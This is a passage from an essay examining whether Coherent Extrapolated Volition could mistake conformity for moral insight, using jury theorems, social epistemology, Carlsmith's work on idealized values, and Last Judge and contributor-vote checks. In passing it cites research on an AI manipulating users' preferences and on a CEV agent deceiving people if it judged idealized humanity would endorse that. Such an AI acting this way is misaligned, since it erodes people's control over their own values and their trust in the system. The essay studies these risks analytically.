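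CEV could also allow for pluralism. Yudkowsky suggests that if people chose to live under it, it should set a few universal background rules and not manage the details of their lives. People might well agree that each community should keep its own customs, and that agreement would also be coherent.

But under joint extrapolation, the AI would put the question to people who had already grown alike. Someone in B today, who thinks grown children should leave home, might want the AI to protect villages where they do. That person's extrapolated version has moved two thirds of the way to A's opinion and may see little worth protecting. The difference would have disappeared only in the AI's model. The real villages would still disagree, but the AI would act on them according to what the people in the model wanted.

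## What distinguishes insight from conformity

When people who have grown up together agree, an AI could treat their agreement as evidence that they are right, or as information about what they have come to want. If they copied one another, their agreement is weaker evidence, but their wishes don't obviously count for less. How strong the evidence is is the easier question, because there is a mathematical theory for it.

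### How much agreement proves

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved the first jury theorem. It applies when a group chooses by majority between two answers, one of them correct, and each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. Adding voters then makes the majority more likely to be right, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

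The theorem needs both conditions. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, so consulting more people makes the result worse. A secret ballot is not enough to make voters independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who never influence one another may still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. Dietrich and List suggest in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this happens in every courtroom. A witness who lies convincingly can mislead all twelve jurors, and adding more jurors would not correct the mistake.

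Theorists can treat voters as independent by holding their shared evidence fixed and asking how likely each voter is to be right given that evidence. But some evidence is misleading, and voters who rely on it are usually wrong. A very large group therefore tends towards the answer its shared evidence supports, even when that answer is wrong.

An AI that extrapolated each person's volition separately would prevent people from copying one another, but it would give them all the same facts, perhaps explained in the same way. If that explanation was slanted, it might bias billions of people in the same direction.

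### Counting independent judgements

A formula shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of numbers. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, take it from a 1985 analysis by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. If *n* people each estimate a quantity, and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, then

effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula gives the size, *m*, of a smaller group of independent people whose average estimate has the same error variance as the full group's. If each person's error has variance *v*, the average of *m* independent estimates has error variance *v/m*. When errors have pairwise correlation *r*, the average of *n* estimates has error variance *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

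For 1,000 people with a correlation of *r* = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / (1 + 99.9), or about 10. Adding more people barely increases it, because it can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 10 here.

| Average correlation between errors | 1,000 people are worth | 8 billion people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 8 billion |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Correlations among real experts are often much higher than 0.1. Broomell and Budescu describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the thirteen about as informative as 1.6 independent people. In other studies of sports, economics and medicine, correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because forecasts also correlate when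 they are all close to the truth.

Nobody knows the corresponding figure for moral opinions. Philosophers have argued about whether it matters how many of them hold a view, but according to *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, neither side had estimated how much dependence harms a group's judgement. An AI could not work out the figure from people's agreement alone, because the formula concerns errors and the AI would first need to know the right answers.

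The formula can still illustrate what joint extrapolation might do. In the earlier example, joint extrapolation raised support for a rule from 60 people in a hundred to 95. If it also raised the correlation between people's errors from 0.1 to 0.5, this wider agreement would be weaker evidence, because the hundred people's judgements would carry as much information as about two independent ones, down from about nine.

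### Followers who think for themselves

A person can learn a view from somebody else without merely repeating it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Learning that a thousand followers agree gives an outsider no more reason to believe the guru than the guru's word alone. A follower's agreement adds evidence only if the follower is more likely to share the guru's belief when it is true than when it is false. Even a follower who occasionally dissents may add no evidence, for example by agreeing 80% of the time whether the belief is true or false.

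Goldman describes two ways a second person's agreement can add support for a view. The second person may have reached the view independently, as when two people witness the same event. Or they may have heard the first person's reasons, thought of objections the first person had missed, and found that those objections failed. The second way favours joint extrapolation. A villager who would never have thought about widows' land without the mill owners could still strengthen the case by testing the mill owners' reasons.

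Some philosophers think that Goldman gives dependent opinions too little credit. In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle holds in general and argues that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people can depend on others autonomously, by checking how reliable a source is and comparing what they hear with what they already know. Their agreement can then count as evidence even though they got the belief from someone else.

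In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses Lackey's argument using the example of a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Suppose the question has two possible answers and Beth is right five times in six. If Chad copies blindly, their shared answer is right 83% of the time. If he catches half of Beth's mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, the answers they agree on are right 91% of the time. If he had worked alone and been as reliable as Beth, the answers they agreed on would be right 96% of the time.

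Barnett accepts that critical copying can add evidence but explains it differently. On his account, a second opinion adds nothing if an observer who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. If Chad always double-checks a copied answer but never changes it, his checking adds no evidence for anyone who knows this about him. Opinions can also be dependent in this sense when the people who hold them have had no contact. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, a method that is 90% reliable and impossible to misapply. They will all give the same answer, so their answers together provide no more evidence than one person's.

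This is a problem for CEV, where low spread counts in an agreement's favour. If an AI can predict every villager's eventual opinion from the mill owners' opinion, then on Barnett's account the villagers' opinions add nothing to the mill owners'.

### When knowledge is the best explanation

The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that outsiders who have no other way to check a view may infer that it is probably true if knowledge is the best explanation for why others agree on it. The people who agree might instead have been lucky, shared a bias, or decided to present a united front. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists wrote a report on atomic radiation that hid their disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject for themselves.

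Miller names three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation. All are matters of degree.

People agree about the same thing only if they share enough standards and concepts. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates approved a document that used terms such as "women's empowerment", which different groups could interpret differently. If they did, the delegates agreed on wording more than on any one view.

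Varied lines of evidence must also appear to support the view, because different methods are unlikely to share the same flaw. No contrary evidence may be ignored or suppressed.

Finally, the people who agree must be socially diverse. Miller imagines studies of several kinds all concluding that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. The evidence looks strong, but tobacco companies helped to pay for every study. Their influence may explain the agreement better than knowledge does, so one would also want agreement from researchers without ties to the industry.

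Agreement among a large and varied group is not enough to show insight, because different biases can push people towards the same conclusion. For about thirty years, most doctors wrongly thought that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, which bacteria usually cause. A prominent scientist had dismissed the bacterial theory, accepted physiology made bacteria seem unlikely to survive in the stomach, and drug companies profited from selling antacids. Miller's later review, *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, gives the moral example of leaders of the world's orthodox religions, who disagree about the most basic doctrines but all reject homosexuality. Miller thinks that this accidental agreement does nothing to support their view.

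Miller's theory is about communities of researchers, who need only accept a view for the purposes of their work, whereas CEV is about what people sincerely want. But his conditions suggest roughly how joint extrapolation could change how strongly agreement indicates insight.

Decades of conversation would probably strengthen the first condition. People from distant cultures who each endorse "respect for the old" may have quite different duties in mind, and an AI that extrapolated them separately might count them as agreeing when they don't. After talking for that long, they would at least know what the others meant.

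Talking with others could improve or distort the evidence people have. They can pool what they have seen, and one person may know of a case that refutes everyone else's theory. But a community can also influence which evidence people notice. If mill owners decide which widows' stories a village repeats, those stories may all support the same conclusion.

Joint extrapolation would weaken the third condition most. All living people are as diverse a group as an AI could consult, but the condition requires that they still differ when they assess the evidence. Villages A, B and C began with different customs and ended up with the same view. They would still have different histories, but an outlook that once led B to question A's assumptions might have disappeared. Joint extrapolation can therefore make an agreement more genuine while giving outsiders less reason to trust it. Better shared understanding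 does not make up for the loss of diversity, because it shows that people agree without showing that they are right.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disputes how much diversity matters. According to Miller's review, he thinks that rigorous methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose, and that too much diversity interferes with them. If he is right, losing diversity would be less serious for scientific questions. His argument is less reassuring for ethics, where people also disagree about the methods.

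### If there is no independent truth

All these arguments assume that there is a right answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Goldman's test also depends on this assumption, because it compares what followers would believe if a claim were true with what they would believe if it were false.

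On questions of fact, it is safe to assume that there is a separate truth for people's agreement to reveal, but the assumption is of little use to a superintelligent AI, which would not need a poll to find out whether widows farm well. It would consult people to learn what matters, and there CEV offers no such separate truth. Arbital observes that nobody can find "murder is wrong" written in the stars or mountains, and it identifies what is right, for a given speaker, with what that person's extrapolated volition would be. An extrapolated volition therefore cannot be wrong in the way a witness to a robbery can, because it determines the right answer, whereas the witness's account does not determine what happened.

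Goldman considers a parallel view of science, though he regards it as extreme. If scientists formed their beliefs entirely by negotiating with one another, without any influence from nature, no scientist's agreement would add evidence for anything. If there are no independent moral facts, this view describes ethics fairly well, and even agreement among people who had never met would be evidence only about those people.

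If we take what each person would want when extrapolated individually as the standard, and treat any further change that comes from extrapolating people together as a distortion, we assume that people judge best alone. Yudkowsky rejected that assumption when he chose joint extrapolation.

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the wider problem. Human beings do not have a list of values stored in the brain that an AI could hold fixed while it improved everything else. On the theory Carlsmith discusses, what is valuable for a person depends on what they would value after some process of idealization. With enough rewiring, a person could come to value eating bricks. Hardly anyone would call the result that person's ideal self, but without an independent truth about what is valuable, it is hard to say what disqualifies it. The same difficulty arises when a person comes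 to share their neighbours' opinions.

### Four meanings of "insight"

A defender of CEV could mean at least four things by insight, and each implies a different account of conformity. The last column of the table applies each meaning to someone who becomes kinder by living with other people, since such growth was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for extrapolating people together.

| Insight means | Conformity is then | Becoming kinder in company is insight if |
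|---|---|---|
| Tracking moral truth | Agreement that would have come about whatever the truth was | Company tends to lead people towards the truth |
| Correcting facts and reasoning | A change that corrects no mistake | The person learned something or spotted a fallacy |
| Responding to reasons one would accept without the crowd | A view that depends on others holding it | The person would also see the point of kindness alone |
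| Reaching a view by a process one endorses | A view that comes from influence one disowns | The person approves of changing in this way |

**Tracking moral truth** suits defenders who, unlike Arbital, believe in moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone would want. They can use Goldman's test and Miller's conditions, and they don't need direct access to the truth, because Miller designed his conditions for people who lack it. But many people who believe in such facts also think the facts could not have been different. If so, it is hard to say what the villagers would have believed if cruelty had been right, so Goldman's comparison has no clear meaning.

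**Correcting facts and reasoning** is the easiest of the four for an AI to apply. Carlsmith describes Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy, although the puppy is a robot without feelings, and Cindy, who believes in raising average happiness but would change her mind if she saw what else that implied. An AI could identify what each had overlooked. But Carlsmith also describes Denny, who knows that $10,000 could save several lives and still plans to buy a piano. He would give the money away if he vividly imagined what saving those lives meant. He has no false belief and has made no obvious error in logic, so his change of heart wouldn't count as insight by this standard. Most of the kindness that people learn from living together probably wouldn't either, so an AI that used this standard would discard much of what Yudkowsky wanted joint extrapolation to capture.

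**Responding to reasons one would accept without the crowd** is closest to the ordinary idea of thinking for oneself. *Puzzles Concerning Epistemic Autonomy* says an autonomous person may be open to outside influence but must still determine things for herself. She can't be expected to check everything, because, as Hardwig (1985) points out in *Epistemic Dependence*, there is too much evidence and life is too short. By this standard, a villager who learned an argument from the mill owners has insight if she would have found it just as convincing coming from a stranger.

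It is hard to decide when to remove the crowd. If the AI removes it at the end of the extrapolation, the children of the mill owners' village would pass, because they sincerely accept the arguments they grew up with and would go on accepting them alone. If the AI removed the crowd from birth, the children would have no language in which to consider an argument. Any useful version of this standard must choose a point in between, and that choice partly determines who counts as conforming.

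**Reaching a view by a process one endorses** can include choosing one's influences. Carlsmith describes Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in. By contrast, a woman who enters a convent hoping that living with the nuns will change her has chosen their influence. On this account, she has not conformed even if she later agrees with them about almost everything.

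Defining insight as a change that people would approve of fits the wording of CEV best, since the last phrases of Yudkowsky's 2004 formula count only the desires that people would want counted. But people's approval can depend on whether the AI asks before or after the change. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who heard about it would call it brainwashing, while someone who had read it would say it had shown them a better way to live. Carlsmith sees problems with relying on either people's actual attitudes or their idealized ones. Someone who grew up under pressure to conform may also have learned to approve of such pressure.

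The village that changed its custom after learning what happened to its widows showed insight under all four meanings. Its people corrected a mistake, for reasons that would persuade a stranger, in a way that few of them would disown. The four meanings may lead to different verdicts on the mill owners' village a generation later. Its children have corrected no mistake, but they might endorse their upbringing, and they would defend their view just as firmly if they moved away.

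### Influence that would work for any message

Carlsmith discusses a criterion that seems to separate the two villages without relying on moral truth. A method of persuasion is less legitimate if it would have worked whatever the message. For example, if an orator could convince you of anything, your agreement isn't evidence for what he said. Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman, a researcher with whom he discussed the idea.

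The mill owners' influence looks suspect by this standard, because they could have united the village behind taking widows' land just as easily. The widows' experience could not have done that, since it would have given people no reason to take the land. Copying the majority is suspect too, because it spreads whichever practice most people already favor, whether burial or cremation. An AI might be able to test for this by changing people's starting beliefs and seeing whether they still end up agreeing.

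But Carlsmith gives a counterexample. People become attached to their home town and family, and would have become attached to a different town or family if they had grown up there. This process could attach people to almost anything, yet few would call their love for their parents a kind of brainwashing. He also notes that the usual reason for distrusting such influence is missing. We distrust an orator who can prove anything because he succeeds whether or not his claims are true, but on the theory Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about values.

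A defender of the criterion could reply that loving one's home town doesn't require anything of anybody else. People who love Lyon don't usually think people from Leeds are making a mistake, and both groups can get what they want. The view that widows should keep their land is different because it concerns how a whole village must treat them. It seems reasonable to expect better support for a view that people want to enforce on others, and CEV matters most where an AI would enforce something on everyone. This distinction preserves the criterion for many moral views while exempting personal attachments. But it doesn't explain what the better support would consist of, and some loyalties, such as patriotism, also involve demands on other people.

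The criterion also misses some suspect influences. A message can manipulate people through its particular content, in a way that no substitute would. The novel that produces egoists may be an example. Passing the test would therefore not show that a change came from insight.

### In defence of socially formed values

A more radical reply is that conformity is not a fault in values. People learn from others what words like "fair" and "cruel" mean and what counts as a good reason. If an AI removed everything in a person's values that depended on who had brought them up, it would have little left to extrapolate. Even inherited concerns are accidental in one sense because, as Carlsmith observes, evolution could have produced creatures very different from us.

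If there is no truth about values apart from what people would want, the comparison with jurors and forecasters is misleading. Copying is a problem for them because it spreads mistakes. On this view, villagers who come to share a custom may be no more mistaken than if they had come to share an accent.

Wanting to live in agreement is also a human value. Couples and friends give up preferences to stay close, and often think the shared life is worth far more. A man who drops an old objection because it was dividing his family may have decided, after thinking carefully for himself, that the family matters more. Whole communities value harmony in this way, and regard someone who insists on a private opinion as selfish and not especially brave. An AI that discounted every view people had adopted for the sake of agreement would side with those who prize independence. CEV is supposed to leave that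 kind of choice to humanity, not to its programmers.

This is a good argument against discounting values merely because they have social origins. It also weakens any account of insight that treats the isolated thinker as the ideal. But it doesn't justify everything that joint extrapolation might produce.

The villagers who depended on the mill kept quiet because they were afraid of losing their flour, not because they loved harmony, and they would probably have preferred to speak freely. Some people also tend to give up more than others to reach agreement. If tenants adjust to landlords much more often than the reverse, the resulting harmony mostly reflects what the landlords wanted. Someone who values agreement can still object to reaching it this way.

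Wanting to agree is also different from wanting the thing people agree on. Nearly everyone in France wants to drive on the right, but mainly because everyone else there does. Their agreement shows that they want a common rule, and gives the British no reason to change sides. Similarly, if B and C adopted A's custom to match their neighbours, the AI should record a wish for a shared custom, rather than three independent wishes for A's.

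People who want harmony usually want it with their real neighbours, not just between versions of themselves in an AI's model. If the AI imposed A's custom on the real B, it might start the sort of quarrel B's people would have given up their own custom to avoid. To take their wish seriously, the AI would have to help the real villages find an arrangement they could share, which might differ from the one chosen by the people in the model.

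## Whether the extrapolated people could correct for conformity themselves

CEV's strongest defence against the objection is that the extrapolated people could correct for conformity themselves. Yudkowsky does not require the AI to extrapolate every social force, and several parts of his proposal let people reject desires and influences they disapprove of. If people would object to agreeing out of conformity, the AI should discover this and leave the conformity out. Nobody would have to decide in advance which kinds of influence are legitimate or what counts as insight, and the programmers would not be forcing a love of independence on people who prefer harmony.

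### The parts of CEV that could remove conformity

The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" would cover people who wish they were braver or more independent. In the example of Fred's plan to kill Steve, the AI looks back through the history of Fred's mind and discovers that hatred lies behind the plan. It could discover in the same way that someone's desire comes from fear of their neighbours. The coherence requirement doesn't take into account how people came to agree, but CEV can examine where a desire came from before applying that requirement.

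Under "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", the AI checks whether Fred wants a desire to count before it works out what kind of AI his extrapolated volition would want. People could therefore choose not to count wishes they hold only because everyone around them holds them.

The AI can also leave out kinds of social influence that people would not want included. Yudkowsky's example is trashy television, but intimidation by mill owners seems a better example.

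Finally, the extrapolated people could rewrite the procedure itself. If they distrusted joint extrapolation, they could vote to model everyone separately, or to include advice and friendship in the model but not threats. Yudkowsky calls this an escape hatch, and wants the rules to change now if people would predictably be horrified by them later.

Yudkowsky would probably not want programmers to write a ban on conformity into the AI. He considers a similar suggestion, that the AI should extrapolate compassion but not hatred, and replies that the preference for compassion came from a human mind, so the AI can extrapolate that preference too. By the same reasoning, people who think conformity is a bad basis for agreement already have the attitude the AI would need to find.

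### Betty's cause

This defence works well for Carlsmith's Betty, who would give up her passion for a cause if she knew that it came from wanting to impress a friend and fit in. The AI would only have to tell its model of Betty where the passion came from. It would not need a theory of insight, because Betty would reject the passion by her own standards.

Correcting for conformity might go too far, since a person can join a good cause for a bad reason. Betty, for example, might have joined the campaign against slavery to impress a friend. After she discarded that motive, the AI would have to let her consider the cause on its merits.

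People may also fail to notice their own conformity. Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, report five studies in which people saw others as more conforming than themselves, on topics from shopping to politics. Many people might therefore want the AI to correct everyone else's conformity but leave their own opinions alone. Better self-knowledge could fix this, so the AI should tell people the truth about themselves before it asks what they want to exclude.

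To correct for conformity, Betty also has to dislike what she learns. She wants to fit in, but she also wants her convictions not to depend on it. Carlsmith asks why a desire about another desire should automatically win such a conflict. In his example, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. It is easy to side with her wish because cruelty is bad, but wanting to belong is less clearly a fault.

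Suppose that Betty stays in the movement for thirty years, learns its arguments and makes most of her friends there. If the AI then told her how her conviction began, she might laugh, say that everyone has to start somewhere, and keep it, even though she would have rejected it if she had been told in the first year.

### Before or after people grow up together

The same thing could happen to a whole population. Suppose that 70 of 100 people today wish they conformed less. The AI models them growing up together, with all the influence they would really have on one another, and at the end 90 approve of conforming. At least 60 of the original 70 must have changed their minds, because no more than ten people still object. Most of the population would exclude the influence if the AI asked them before they grew up together, but nearly all would endorse it if asked afterward.

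The figures do not show why these people changed. They may have admired independence only because they had never had to hold a community together, and then learned that giving way is often considerate. Or they may have come to approve of conforming because everyone around them approved of it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study a related problem, in which an AI's actions change what a person wants. In one example, Bob does not want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it showed him enough to make him a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see more. It seems obvious here that the system should respect Bob's original wishes, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure.

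Carroll and colleagues find problems with relying on either people's original preferences or their changed ones. A system that serves people's original preferences can lock them in. For example, a therapy chatbot might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought because its user endorsed them at the start, even if he would later have questioned them. A system that tries to satisfy preferences as they change has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. The researchers compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either risks undesirable influence or makes the AI so cautious that in many settings it would do nothing. In CEV, the people in the model influence one another and the AI is not trying to please them, but it still has to choose between their earlier and later attitudes.

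If the AI asks people before extrapolating them, they decide without having had the experience they are deciding about, and they might exclude something they would have valued. For example, someone who becomes kinder because their friends would be ashamed of cruelty has partly conformed, and a rule against conformity could remove that kindness. The wish for independence may itself come from a culture that praises it.

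The AI might also be able to remove only part of the influence. Yudkowsky asks whether Fred wants one of his own desires to count, so the AI might make the 70 less conforming and leave the other 30 as they are. That could still help the 30, because people find it much easier to dissent when they have an ally. But the mill owners could keep pressuring anyone who had not asked for protection.

If the AI asks people about conformity only at the end of the extrapolation, they will judge its influence by standards it may have given them. Kazeev and Phan describe a similar problem with deception. If a CEV agent concluded that idealized humanity would endorse some kinds of well-meant deception, it would deceive people. Likewise, an agent that found idealized people content to conform would have no reason to discount their agreement.

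Yudkowsky's discussion of wisdom favours asking early. He says that any judgement of what is wiser has to start from the present self. In his example, you can't ask how you would define the invented word "flongy" if you were flongier, because you would need the definition before you could imagine the change. But you can ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then put the question to that wiser self, and repeat this until the answer settles, while keeping track of the growing distance from where you started.

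Growing up together is not one of the improvements he mentions in that passage. The AI could therefore give each person more knowledge and time to think, ask which kinds of influence they would accept, and only then let them grow up together. This is probably the best order for a defender to choose, because people would know what each kind of influence does before it affected them any further. They would still have the opinions that earlier conformity had given them.

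The choice could still be hard. Carlsmith observes that knowing you would approve of a change afterwards does not settle whether you should make it. If the AI told the 70 that most of them would eventually be happy to conform, they might not know whether to take this as reassurance or a warning.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggests idealizing people in small steps, with the people at each step approving the next. In an invented example, the AI asks the hundred people every ten years whether to continue.

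| Years of growing up together | Approve of conforming | Would continue for ten more years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 55 |
| 10 | 45 | 65 |
| 20 | 70 | 80 |
| 30 | 90 | 95 |

A majority agrees to every step, even though 70 people initially wanted to move in the opposite direction. The AI could prevent this by giving the original people a veto over every later stage, but they might also veto moral progress they did not yet understand. The commenter acknowledges the related problem that early steps of idealization can fundamentally change the balance of power within a group.

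Yudkowsky's search for coherence could make matters worse, because it may try a second order of evaluation if the first fails. He does not say which two orders he has in mind, but one might ask people to judge the influence before it changes them and the other might ask them afterward. If the AI needed 80% agreement, it would then reject the first order, where only 70 people agree, and accept the second, where 90 do.

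### More than one stable answer

Whether the AI excludes or includes social pressure at the start, the extrapolated people could want to keep the result, and so not use their power to rewrite the procedure. If the AI excludes the pressure, they may go on valuing independence and see no reason to let it back in. If the AI includes it, 90 of them end up approving of it.

Yudkowsky accepts that something like this could happen. Different reasonable starting procedures might all lead to the same endpoint, or they might lead to several, each best by its own standard. He suggests that the AI could survey the possibilities and predict what humane philosophers would think of them, to see whether one was obviously best. If several remained, he would accept any that gave people a good place to live. He says that small accidents, even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window, affect the future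 anyway.

That attitude is sensible for differences that don't matter much. It is less satisfying here, because a conformist world could be pleasant for people who no longer minded what they had lost. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, does not assume that flourishing has a single coherent endpoint, and aims to support many people pursuing different goals.

Extrapolated people's approval of the endpoint they reach is weak evidence in its favour. Carlsmith writes that "self-ratification is too cheap". Someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you regard the brainwashing as a revelation. But he is also dissatisfied with relying only on people's present attitudes, because then nobody could be wrong about how they ought to be idealized.

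Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics without objective moral truths, examines this problem for a single person in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He imagines someone thinking about their values in a mansion, with a superintelligent adviser that can run experiments on simulated copies of them. One copy might discover the same books in a different order, and another might grow up in a richer or poorer family. If slightly different versions of the process led this person to confidently hold very different values, Gloor would call their values under-defined, because nothing about the person as they are now would determine which result was correct.

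The person has to decide, among other things, how much social influence to allow. Years of thinking alone could make them lonely and bored, which might distort their conclusions. In company, they would want to make a good impression and would sympathize with the values of people they love. Gloor also discusses what Wei Dai, a writer on LessWrong, has suggested, that competition for status shapes much of how people reason today. Without that competition, people might think more carefully, but they might also adopt strange or extreme values that they could never live by, because the need to get on with others would no longer keep them in check.

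The order of events matters too. In one model that Gloor mentions, people become more attached to their principles each time they reach a settled position, so ideas they meet early have an advantage. He concludes that no single moment is right for everyone to stop being open-minded and start forming convictions. People have a good reason to commit early if they don't trust themselves to resist unwanted changes of opinion during the process. For this reason, the 70 people who wish they conformed less could reasonably hold on to that wish. But Gloor describes people deciding only for themselves, whereas in CEV the decision about when to ask affects everyone.

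Another of Yudkowsky's principles may help with that decision: an initial dynamic should not begin with steps that people can't reverse. This is one reason he wants humanity to decide collectively at first. People could then choose a system that grants individual wishes, but if they started with that system, they could not change to collective decisions.

Applied to social influence, the same caution seems to favour modelling people separately at first and pooling their wishes. They could then ask the AI to let them influence one another. People who had grown up together could ask the AI to separate them, but by then they might no longer want to be separated. A defender of joint extrapolation could answer that isolation may also be irreversible, because people left alone long enough might stop wanting company. This loss of interest seems less likely over a short period, since they would start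 with memories of friends and family.

### What a Last Judge could see

If the extrapolated people can't be trusted to notice their own conformity, someone outside the extrapolation might. The obvious candidate is the Last Judge. Yudkowsky would choose a judge who is tolerant and broad-minded, but he is unsure whether a safe design would need one.

The judge would be most useful if the AI had misunderstood its task and produced something monstrous. Moral change would be harder for the judge to assess. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to the America of 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He expects something about the future to horrify us however good it is, so the judge would have to approve some outcomes despite that horror.

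Consensus reached through conformity may not horrify the Last Judge. People who copy the majority usually spread whatever opinion is already common, so the result could look much like what the judge's own neighbours believe. The judge could therefore be more likely to stop moral growth than to stop conformity. A judge in 1800, for example, might have been shocked by a world without slavery but untroubled by one where everyone was comfortable with it.

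The outcome also does not show how people came to agree on it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the judge can see a disturbing result and read philosophical justifications for it. But people who had grown up under the mill owners could also defend their beliefs thoughtfully. The judge might conform too. Asch's students often gave in to a handful of strangers about the length of a line, and the judge would be alone in disagreeing with what seemed to be a wiser version of all humanity.

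A judge who suspected conformity could not ask the AI to try again with less social pressure. Yudkowsky would let the judge reject the result but not adjust it, because a judge who could adjust it might gain control over it. Arbital suggests that if the judge says no, the programmers should learn nothing else, and gives the hypothetical example of a judge in a room with explosives that go off after a negative answer. This would make it harder for the programmers to keep trying until they got a future they liked. But if conformity was the problem, they wouldn't find out and might make the same mistake again.

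One could instead extrapolate the judge, who would then better understand an unfamiliar future. But Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* that the procedure used to improve the judge may share a mistaken assumption with the procedure the judge is meant to check. If the AI extrapolated the judge by having them grow up with everyone else, the judge would probably share the consensus.

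Requiring the improved judge to approve of how the AI had improved them would not solve this. In Cederborg's example, the AI extrapolates a man called Steve and produces a mind called Dave, who approves of any procedure that produces Dave. Steve does not understand what is happening. He might object to being represented by Dave if he did, but Dave is satisfied. The requirement therefore favors minds like Dave over minds that see what went wrong. With conformity, it would accept a judge who had never noticed giving in to others and exclude one who recognized and regretted it. Cederborg does not oppose having such a judge. He compares it to a seat belt, which is worth having but dangerous if the driver thinks it protects against everything.

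### A vote by the project's contributors

Arbital proposes a check by a group of people in case most of humanity is selfish even after extrapolation. For example, 90% might vote to let people own artificial beings that can suffer, as long as they themselves were among the owners.

The AI would first extrapolate everyone. It would then extrapolate only the project's contributors, weighted by how much they had contributed, and let them accept or reject the first result, but not change it. If they rejected it, the AI would extrapolate humanity again, leaving out any decision-making that would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors would vote on this second result too, and if they rejected it, the AI would shut down safely.

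Extrapolated contributors would understand the future better than a present-day judge, and might recognize conformity if they examined how people had come to agree. But in Arbital's description, they judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow, and are not supposed to reject it just because they hope for something better. The mill owners' village is not horrible, since its widows keep their land and everyone is content with that.

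The second extrapolation might help by accident. If the mill owners would ignore everybody else's wishes when nobody could stop them, the AI would leave out that part of their decision-making, and their neighbours might grow up under less pressure. But this would happen only if the contributors had already rejected the first result, and it would do nothing about people who copy one another with good intentions.

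The contributors' own agreement may have the same weakness as humanity's, depending on how the AI extrapolates them. If they grow up with everyone else, they will probably come to share the general view. If they grow up only with one another, they will be a small group who already agreed enough to build the same machine, and like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Weighting votes by contribution makes the result even less informative. If one founder had made 60% of the contribution, that founder alone would decide a weighted majority vote.

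Extrapolating each contributor separately would be the best check on conformity, and Arbital's short definition of CEV allows it, since it does not mention growing up together. The contributors would still have similar training and interests, but they could not pressure one another during the extrapolation, and they would not have lived through whatever changed everyone else. They would also have missed anything that people can learn only by living together, so they might reject humanity's consensus either because humanity had conformed or because they had not learned what everyone else had.

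## Checks that could be added to the extrapolation

If neither the coherence requirement nor the extrapolated people reliably detect conformity, the programmers could have the AI test an agreement before acting on it. This would fit a safety rule in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, which is roughly to trust no procedure until you have seen it work better than you do. But it would require relaxing his rule that programmers may look only for coherence.

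An AI that can extrapolate people once can do it again under different conditions. It could

1. extrapolate people alone as well as together,
2. change who speaks first and whom people trust,
3. give the opposite view the same social backing,
4. separate people after they agree, or
5. let people exchange arguments without seeing who or how many hold each view.

The check that gives the opposite view the same backing applies a published criterion, and the check that changes the speakers extends a suggestion by Yudkowsky. The other checks were devised for this report from the designs of conformity experiments, and other people may have thought of them before.

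Suppose an AI extrapolates what people in two villages would think about whether a widow may keep her husband's land. In each village, 60% would say she may if the AI extrapolated everyone alone, and 95% would say so if it extrapolated them growing up together for thirty years. In the first village, a widow called Marta points out that widowers keep any land their wives brought to the marriage. Few people would have thought of this alone. Nobody can explain the difference, and most opponents change their minds. In the second village, nobody makes Marta's argument. The mill owners think widows should keep the land, and their neighbours start agreeing to stay on good terms with them, then later agree sincerely.

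### Extrapolating people alone and together

The AI can run the extrapolation twice, once with people alone and once with them together, giving them the same knowledge and time to think in both runs. If 93 people said "keep" alone and 95 said it together, pressure during the extrapolation could not explain the agreement. A large gap would mean that people's influence on one another produced much of the agreement.

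Both villages have a gap of 35, so this comparison can't distinguish Marta's argument from the mill owners' favour. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) observe that people who think carefully about a moral case normally work out their own response and then discuss it with others. If such discussion is part of good moral thinking, a view isn't suspect just because people reach it only through discussion.

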